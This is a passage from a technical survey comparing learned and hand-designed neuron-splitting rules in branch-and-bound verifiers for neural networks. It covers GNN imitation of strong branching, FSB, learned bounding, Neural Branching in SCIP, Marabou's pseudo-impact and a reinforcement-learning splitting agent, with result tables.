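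Full strong branching would have been too slow to run on these networks, but Lu and Kumar had already run some complete searches with strong branching on a shortlist to generate training data. Running the GNN on the same properties and comparing branch counts would have shown the gap between the GNN and the shortlist version it was trained to imitate. The branching comparisons in the two 2021 papers don't include strong branching either.

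### The comparison with FSB

De Palma and colleagues compared the GNN with their own rule, FSB, which bounds the children of a few shortlisted splits in every subproblem. Kumar co-authored both the GNN and FSB papers, so the comparison did not come from a rival group. They tested 100 properties on each of the three CIFAR-10 networks, limited each search to one hour, and counted unfinished searches as 3,600 seconds. Every rule ran on a GPU in the same verifier, which computed output bounds with the iterative method Proximal.

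They retrained the GNN with Proximal in place of the LP solver but left out online learning because it had made only a modest difference in the original tests. The verifier also computed upper bounds on each subproblem's relaxation, partly to give the GNN as many dual values as possible.

| Branching rule | Base: seconds | Base: subproblems | Wide: seconds | Wide: subproblems | Deep: seconds | Deep: subproblems |
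|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BaBSR | 823 | 146,700 | 524 | 67,496 | 234 | 15,443 |
| BaBSR with FSB's modified score | 704 | 125,989 | 300 | 38,477 | 256 | 13,573 |
| GNN | 634 | 92,904 | 275 | 25,337 | 88 | 3,959 |
| FSB | 546 | 85,434 | 247 | 20,324 | 32 | 1,702 |

The GNN again beat BaBSR on every network, this time with a different bounding method and far larger trees. FSB, which needs no training, did better than the GNN. On the Wide network, the modified score alone gave 90 per cent of the GNN's time saving.

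Unfinished searches make the averages harder to interpret. On Base, the GNN ran out of time on 14 properties and FSB on 12. Those two extra properties account for up to 72 of the 87 seconds between the averages, so FSB's lead there is slight. On Wide, both rules failed on six properties, which add 216 seconds to each average. The remaining properties contribute 59 seconds to the GNN's average and 31 to FSB's, a much larger relative difference than the one between the full averages of 275 and 247. On Deep, FSB solved every property and the GNN missed one, which accounts for up to 36 of the 56 seconds between them, but FSB also visited 57 per cent fewer subproblems.

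### Why an untrained rule won

FSB measures the effect of its shortlisted splits before choosing one, whereas the GNN only predicts the effect. The fallback catches only the GNN's worst choices, after it has made them.

The GNN's speed also mattered much less in this experiment. The GNN had been appealing because it could approximate strong branching without solving thousands of LPs, but FSB avoids those LPs too. De Palma and colleagues report that branching took a negligible share of the time with every rule, so the comparison depended on the quality of the splits.

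Differences between the networks may explain why FSB's lead was largest on Deep. If the retrained GNN learned from Base alone, as the original did, it had to generalize to a network with more layers. FSB avoids this problem because it runs its tests on the network the verifier is checking.

The lack of online learning could explain why FSB was 14 per cent faster on Base, since online learning had saved between 6 and 23 per cent on that network in the original tests. It is unlikely to explain why FSB was 63 per cent faster on Deep, where online learning had saved only 4 per cent.

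Two other differences may have contributed. The GNN learned to rank splits by m, which adds the children's gains, whereas FSB compares splits by their worse child. Proximal stops before reaching the LP's exact solution, so the values it gives the GNN are less accurate than those from an LP solver. No experiment separates these effects, so their relative importance is unknown.

### A second GNN for the bounds

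Jaeckle and colleagues combined the branching GNN with their second GNN, which computes the lower bounds. The second GNN takes as input the relaxation's current dual variables and the direction in which supergradient ascent, the standard method, would move them. It then outputs its own direction. They prove that, with suitable weights, this GNN can reproduce supergradient ascent exactly. In the experiments, they ran it for 100 steps, compared with 500 for the standard method.

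The bounding GNN had to train on subproblems like those it would be used on, but the subproblems a search produces depend on the bounds. Jaeckle and colleagues therefore trained it in three rounds on 100 easy properties. The first round used searches guided by supergradient ascent, and the later rounds added subproblems from searches that used the GNN itself. The whole process took 72 hours. As a safeguard, the verifier switches to supergradient ascent if the GNN doesn't raise a child's bound far enough above its parent's, and keeps using it for every subproblem below that child.

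The test properties were also published as a benchmark called OVAL. Many earlier benchmarks used the same ε for every image, so most of their properties were either false or very easy to prove. OVAL gives each image its own ε, chosen with BaBSR so that the property is probably true but takes a long time to prove.

The results below are average times in seconds on the full benchmark, with a limit of one hour.

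| Bounding method | Branching rule | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LP solver | BaBSR | 1,588 | 2,918 | 3,007 |
| LP solver | GNN | 753 | 1,818 | 1,967 |
| Supergradient ascent | BaBSR | 277 | 624 | 242 |
| GNN | BaBSR | 220 | 514 | 215 |
| GNN | GNN | 131 | 269 | 76 |

Replacing the LP solver saved more time than replacing BaBSR's branching rule. Even with BaBSR's rule, supergradient ascent took about a third as long as the branching GNN with LPs on Base, and about an eighth as long on Deep. Part of this gain came from hardware, since the LP versions ran on one processor and the supergradient versions ran on a GPU and four processors. The faster methods visited many more subproblems. On Base, supergradient ascent visited 8,654, compared with 604 for the branching GNN with LPs.

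The branching GNN remained useful when a bounding GNN made the bounds faster to compute. Learned branching cut the average time by 40 per cent on Base, 48 per cent on Wide and 65 per cent on Deep when the versions with and without it both used the bounding GNN. Jaeckle and colleagues trained a new branching GNN for this combination, using the learned bounds in place of the LP solver.

In a further test on 100 Base properties, every image had the same ε, set in turn to 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.25. The pair of GNNs solved more properties than supergradient ascent with BaBSR's rule at all four values. This partly answers the objection that the original properties favoured the GNN, because BaBSR had no role in choosing ε here. However, the two methods differed in both bounding and branching, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of imitating strong branching.

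The paper doesn't compare the GNNs with FSB, although it cites the work that introduced FSB. A smaller test, on about 100 OVAL properties per network from the 2020 verification competition, allows a rough comparison. On the Base, Wide and Deep networks, the two GNNs together took 48, 57 and 74 per cent less time than supergradient ascent with BaBSR's rule. In the experiment by De Palma and colleagues, switching from BaBSR's rule to FSB saved 34, 53 and 86 per cent. The baselines and machines differed, and the properties may have too, so these figures don't show which approach is faster. But FSB's savings came from changing only the branching rule, whereas the GNNs also replaced the bounding method.

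## Other ways to learn which neuron to split

Lu and Kumar trained their GNN on strong branching labels that took hundreds of hours to compute, and ran it inside a neural network verifier. Another group computed such labels much faster on GPUs and used the trained model in a general MIP solver. Two rules in Marabou don't use strong branching. One updates its estimates while the verifier works on a problem, and the other learns from the size of the search trees its splits produce.

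### Imitation in a general MIP solver

In *Solving Mixed Integer Programs Using Neural Networks* (2020), Nair, Bartunov and colleagues trained a GNN called Neural Branching to imitate full strong branching in the MIP solver SCIP. One of their six datasets came from neural network verification. Each problem in it checks whether a convolutional network is robust around one MNIST image. After SCIP simplified the problems, the median one had 1,629 variables, about 170 of them binary.

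To produce the labels, they wrote an LP solver based on the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). Each step finds a nearby point that satisfies the linear equations, clips every variable to its limits, and updates a correction term. Finding the point takes most of the time because it requires solving a large linear system. A trial split changes only one variable's limits, so the matrix in that system is the same for every trial at a given subproblem. A GPU can therefore process all the trials together.

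On one MIP benchmark with 6,100 variables, full strong branching at the root required about 12,200 LPs. The GPU solver ran 100 steps on all of them in 5.4 seconds. A conventional solver, at 4.5 seconds per LP, would have needed more than 15 hours. The values after 100 steps are approximate, but they correlated closely with the exact ones, and the labels are only used to rank the candidates.

In the MIP formulation of a ReLU, the intermediate bounds l and u are coefficients in the constraints, so sharing one matrix means keeping them fixed during the trials. The labels therefore miss any benefit a split would bring by narrowing other neurons' bounds.

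Nair and colleagues multiplied each candidate's two gains to get its score, then divided each score by the sum of all the scores to get probabilities. The GNN learned to reproduce these probabilities. Its input was Gasse and colleagues' graph of variables and constraints, which Lu and Kumar had thought poorly suited to verification.

Nair and colleagues tried two ways to prepare the model for the subproblems it would reach after making mistakes. In the first, they made 10 per cent of the splits at random while collecting examples. In the second, called DAgger, they used a trained model to guide the search and recorded what strong branching would have chosen at each subproblem. For each dataset, they kept whichever form of training worked best on the validation problems.

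The table gives the average time on the verification problems to bring the upper and lower bounds on the optimum within 5 per cent of each other. A run that failed to do so within 10,000 seconds counted as 100,000 seconds. Neural Diving is a second model that proposes values for the binary variables.

| Method | Penalised average, seconds |
|---|---:|
| SCIP with tuned settings | 1,129 |
| SCIP with full strong branching | 121 |
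| Neural Branching | 22 |
| SCIP with tuned settings and Neural Diving | 1,499 |
| Neural Branching and Neural Diving | 10 |

Full strong branching did better than SCIP's tuned default here, even though it tested every candidate at every subproblem. Each decision takes far less time because these problems are small, with about 170 binary variables compared with 1,300 unstable ReLUs on the CIFAR-10 Base network. The timeout penalty exaggerates the differences. If 1 per cent of the tuned solver's runs timed out, they would account for 1,000 of its 1,129 seconds, and its time on a typical problem could be much closer to Neural Branching's.

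Unlike Lu and Kumar's, the experiment also compares a learned rule with the strong branching rule it learned from. On both training and test problems, Neural Branching's bounds were much closer in quality to those from the GPU version of strong branching than to those from random choices. So, at least on small networks, a model can imitate strong branching well without a graph designed for verification.

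However, the test differed slightly from verification, where a verifier can stop once it has determined the sign of the optimum. Nair and colleagues could not express this stopping rule as a fixed gap, so they used the 5 per cent target instead. They also compared their model only with SCIP's rules, so the results don't show how it would perform against a dedicated verifier. Neural Branching used a GPU, but SCIP did not.

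### Pseudo-impact in Marabou

Marabou's pseudo-impact rule learns during the search and needs no training examples. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, based it on a measure of how badly a relaxed solution violates the ReLUs. For a ReLU with input z and output a, the error is

min(a − z, a).

The first term is the error if the ReLU is active, and the second is the error if it is inactive. Within the triangle relaxation, both are at least zero, and the smaller is zero only if a is the correct output. The sum of infeasibilities adds up the smaller error over all ReLUs. Marabou requires its relaxed solutions to violate the property, so a solution with a sum of zero is a real counterexample.

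An LP cannot minimise this sum directly because of the minimum inside it. Marabou's procedure, DeepSoI, instead chooses one of the two terms for each ReLU, which makes the sum linear:

1. Choose the terms that match the current LP solution, and minimise their sum with an LP. Call the result c.
2. Pick a ReLU at random, switch it to its other term, and solve the LP again to get c′.
3. Keep the switch with probability min(1, exp(−β(c′ − c))), where β = 10. A switch that lowers the sum is always kept.
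4. Repeat until the sum reaches zero or the procedure has rejected two switches.

Each switch also shows how much the phase of that ReLU affects the sum. Marabou records the change Δ = |c′ − c| and updates the ReLU's pseudo-impact, PI:

PI ← γ · PI + (1 − γ) · Δ,

with γ = 0.5. If DeepSoI finds no counterexample, Marabou splits the ReLU with the highest value. The measurements take no extra LPs, because DeepSoI has already solved them in its search for a counterexample.

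A large Δ means that the two phases give very different sums, but the split may not help both children. In the earlier two-neuron network, with neuron 1 in its active term, the lowest sum is 0.4 for either of neuron 2's terms, so switching neuron 2 gives Δ = 0. Switching neuron 1 raises the sum by 1.4 or 2.0, depending on neuron 2's term. Pseudo-impact would therefore favour neuron 1, although only splitting neuron 2 finishes the proof at once.

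### The problem of an empty history

The name pseudo-impact comes from the pseudocosts of MIP solvers. Pseudocosts directly measure the rise in the bound, but only for variables that the solver has already split. Pseudo-impact is a less direct measure, but it can be computed for a ReLU that Marabou has never split. It also gives recent measurements more weight, because they are more likely to apply to the current part of the search.

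Both rules lack data at the start, when choices matter most. Every pseudo-impact begins at zero and stays there until DeepSoI happens to switch that ReLU. If DeepSoI accepted half of its proposed switches, it would make about four per subproblem, so measuring each of 1,000 ReLUs once would take at least 250 subproblems.

Starting the pseudo-impact at zero also distorts its first few values. A ReLU measured once with Δ = 4 has a pseudo-impact of 2, while one measured twice with Δ = 3 both times has 2.25 and ranks higher.

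SCIP fills this gap with reliability branching, which begins with strong branching. Wu and colleagues use a fixed rule for the first few levels of the tree, for example at depths below three. Davis and colleagues added a lookahead to pseudo-impact, which covers the same part of the search by simulating splits.

Wu and colleagues tested the rule on 990 problems from 11 networks, which classified digits, small photographs and traffic signs or estimated an aircraft's position on a taxiway. With a limit of one hour, Marabou solved 463 problems without DeepSoI, using a rule that estimates how many bounds a split will tighten. Adding DeepSoI raised the total to 711, and replacing the splitting rule with pseudo-impact raised it to 730. (The 711 should perhaps be 713, the sum of the results for the individual networks.)

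So most of the improvement came from DeepSoI itself. Pseudo-impact solved nine more problems on one taxiway network but five fewer on one digit network. Running both rules in parallel solved 742 problems, which suggests that they fail on somewhat different ones. Since DeepSoI chooses its switches at random, chance may also explain part of the difference.

Search feedback can also guide the order in which a verifier explores subproblems. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) introduces ABONN, which estimates how likely each subproblem is to contain a counterexample and adapts the order in the style of Monte Carlo tree search. ABONN was tested on 552 problems. It ranks subproblems, so a verifier that uses it still needs a rule for choosing which neuron to split.

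### Reinforcement learning from subtree size

Swisa and Katz trained a splitting rule with reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns which lead to higher total reward. They built the rule into Marabou for settings where users check many related properties of the same network. They discuss only one earlier learned rule for verification, the GNN of Jaeckle, Lu and Kumar.

The agent's input, or state, describes the current subproblem. For each ReLU, it includes the intermediate bounds, whether the phase is fixed, and the scores from several existing rules, such as BaBSR. It also includes the depth in the tree, the number of splits so far and the number of ReLUs not yet fixed. In each action, the agent picks an unfixed ReLU and the phase to explore first.

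Swisa and Katz first tried the usual reward of −1 per step, but it did not guide the agent well. They suggest that the search space was too large. Their discount factor of 0.9 may be another reason, if they also used it in this first attempt. It makes each reward count 10 per cent less than the one before, so the total is −9.95 after 50 splits and would approach only −10 in an endless search. The agent could therefore hardly have distinguished 50 splits from 5,000.

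The reward they adopted is a single penalty for each split, given when the verifier has finished everything below it:

R = −(splits made in the subtree) / (2^k − 1),

where k is the number of unfixed neurons before the split. The denominator is the largest number of splits the subtree could contain. With k = 10, for example, a subtree of 100 splits gives a penalty of about −0.1.

This scaling makes the penalty nearly zero near the top of the tree. With k = 50, a subtree of a thousand splits and one of a million both give penalties smaller than a billionth. The agent also learns from penalties further down, but the discount weakens them at each step. For early splits, the agent probably relies heavily on what it has learned from other rules.

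An agent trained from scratch brought no improvement, so Swisa and Katz used deep Q-learning from demonstrations. The agent first trained on searches guided by Marabou's existing rules. One part of the loss trained it to predict each action's long-term reward, and another pushed the demonstrated action's value above the others. The agent then chose actions itself, some at random, while the weight on imitation gradually fell.

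Training used 5,000 splitting steps with demonstrations and 40,000 without, and took about two hours. Swisa and Katz trained one agent on the standard safety properties of the 45 ACAS Xu networks and another on robustness properties of a single ACAS Xu network. In the tests, every method used pseudo-impact's procedure for the first three splits, so the comparison covers only later choices. Each property had a one-hour limit, and timeouts count as one hour in the averages.

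| Rule | Safety: solved of 170 | Safety: mean seconds | Robustness: solved of 2,970 | Robustness: mean seconds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Learned agent | 147 | 693 | 2,848 | 328 |
| Polarity | 143 | 771 | 2,826 | 349 |
| BaBSR | 145 | 776 | 2,794 | 377 |
| Pseudo-impact | 107 | 1,347 | 2,407 | 750 |

Polarity is a simple rule that favours splitting ReLUs whose bounds are balanced around zero. Compared with polarity, the agent cut the average time by 10 per cent on safety properties and 6 per cent on robustness properties. The largest reduction that Swisa and Katz report, 56 per cent, was against pseudo-impact, the weakest rule in both tests.

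The agent saved time over polarity by timing out less often. Excluding timeouts, the safety averages are 238 seconds for the agent and 237 for polarity, and the robustness averages are 188 and 183. The agent may still have been faster on the problems that both solved, because its averages include some harder ones that polarity did not solve.

Swisa and Katz also claim that the agent substantially reduces the number of solver iterations, but their figures only partly support this. The agent averaged 5 to 6 per cent more iterations than polarity in both tests, and 8 per cent more than BaBSR on the safety properties. These averages include unfinished searches, where a faster rule fits more iterations into the hour, so they don't show which rule builds smaller trees.

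The robustness test may also include some of the training problems. About 5 per cent of the 3,000 properties were reportedly used for training, which would leave about 2,850 for testing, but the results cover 2,970.

The evaluation doesn't compare the agent with one trained only on demonstrations, so we can't tell how much reinforcement learning added to imitation. It also lacks a comparison with a verifier that splits inputs, which would show whether a better rule for splitting ReLUs is worth having on networks with so few inputs. The agent settled 86 per cent of its safety properties within an hour. Bunel and colleagues' input-splitting verifier settled nearly all of its ACAS Xu properties, but the hardware and the exact sets of properties differed.

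### Immediate labels and delayed rewards

A strong branching label measures what a split does to the next two bounds. It is available immediately, and one subproblem can provide labels for every candidate. But a model trained on these labels also learns strong branching's greedy choices. In the earlier example, neuron A would get the better label, although splitting neuron B leads to a smaller tree.

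Subtree size ranks A and B in the opposite order. The tree below A contains seven splits and the tree below B contains three, so with five unfixed neurons, Swisa and Katz's penalties would be −0.23 for A and −0.10 for B. Nair and colleagues point out that, in general, imitation can do no better than the best available expert, whereas reinforcement learning potentially can.

It is hard to tell which choice deserves the credit. B receives the smaller penalty only if the agent also chooses well in both of B's children. Otherwise B looks like a poor split, so its measured value changes as the agent improves. The verifier also explores only the subtree of the split it made, so the size of the tree below A remains unknown. If the search times out on a hard property, the splits near the root receive no penalty, because their subtrees never close.

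Pseudo-impact avoids this delay by measuring each switch immediately. But it measures only how a ReLU's phase affects the current relaxation so, like a strong branching label, it doesn't account for later splits.

A natural next step would be to combine the two kinds of signal. Swisa and Katz took their demonstrations from fast rules, so their agent never learned from strong branching. Strong branching labels could give such an agent a better starting point, and rewards from complete searches could then correct its greedy choices. But this would require much of the offline work that their two-hour training avoids.

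### Ties to the training data

Davis and colleagues object that learned rules need offline training and are usually tied to the distribution of their training data, which makes them hard to compare with general-purpose rules. This objection doesn't apply to pseudo-impact, which starts from scratch on each problem, but it does apply to the others. Lu and Kumar's GNN did not transfer from CIFAR-10 to MNIST. Nair and colleagues trained a separate model for each dataset, and their verification problems all involved the same network, so they tested transfer only to new images. Swisa and Katz used separate agents even for two kinds of property on ACAS Xu networks, and they leave transfer to other architectures for future work.

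There is also evidence of useful transfer within a narrower range. Lu and Kumar's GNN worked on larger CIFAR-10 networks. The safety agent was trained on about ten properties, so most of the 45 networks in its test were new to it. It still solved slightly more properties than any fixed rule, but its lead over BaBSR was only two properties, and the networks all perform the same task.

General-purpose rules don't work equally well everywhere either. In Marabou, pseudo-impact solved more properties than BaBSR on two of the larger MNIST networks that Davis and colleagues tested. On the ACAS Xu robustness properties, it timed out 563 times, compared with 176 for BaBSR. But users can switch between these rules without collecting new examples, which matters most if they verify a different network each time.

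Davis and colleagues suggest that a learned rule could also choose the shortlist for lookahead, though they did not test this. Trying the shortlisted splits would then catch many of the model's errors on unfamiliar problems, as long as the shortlist included at least one good split.
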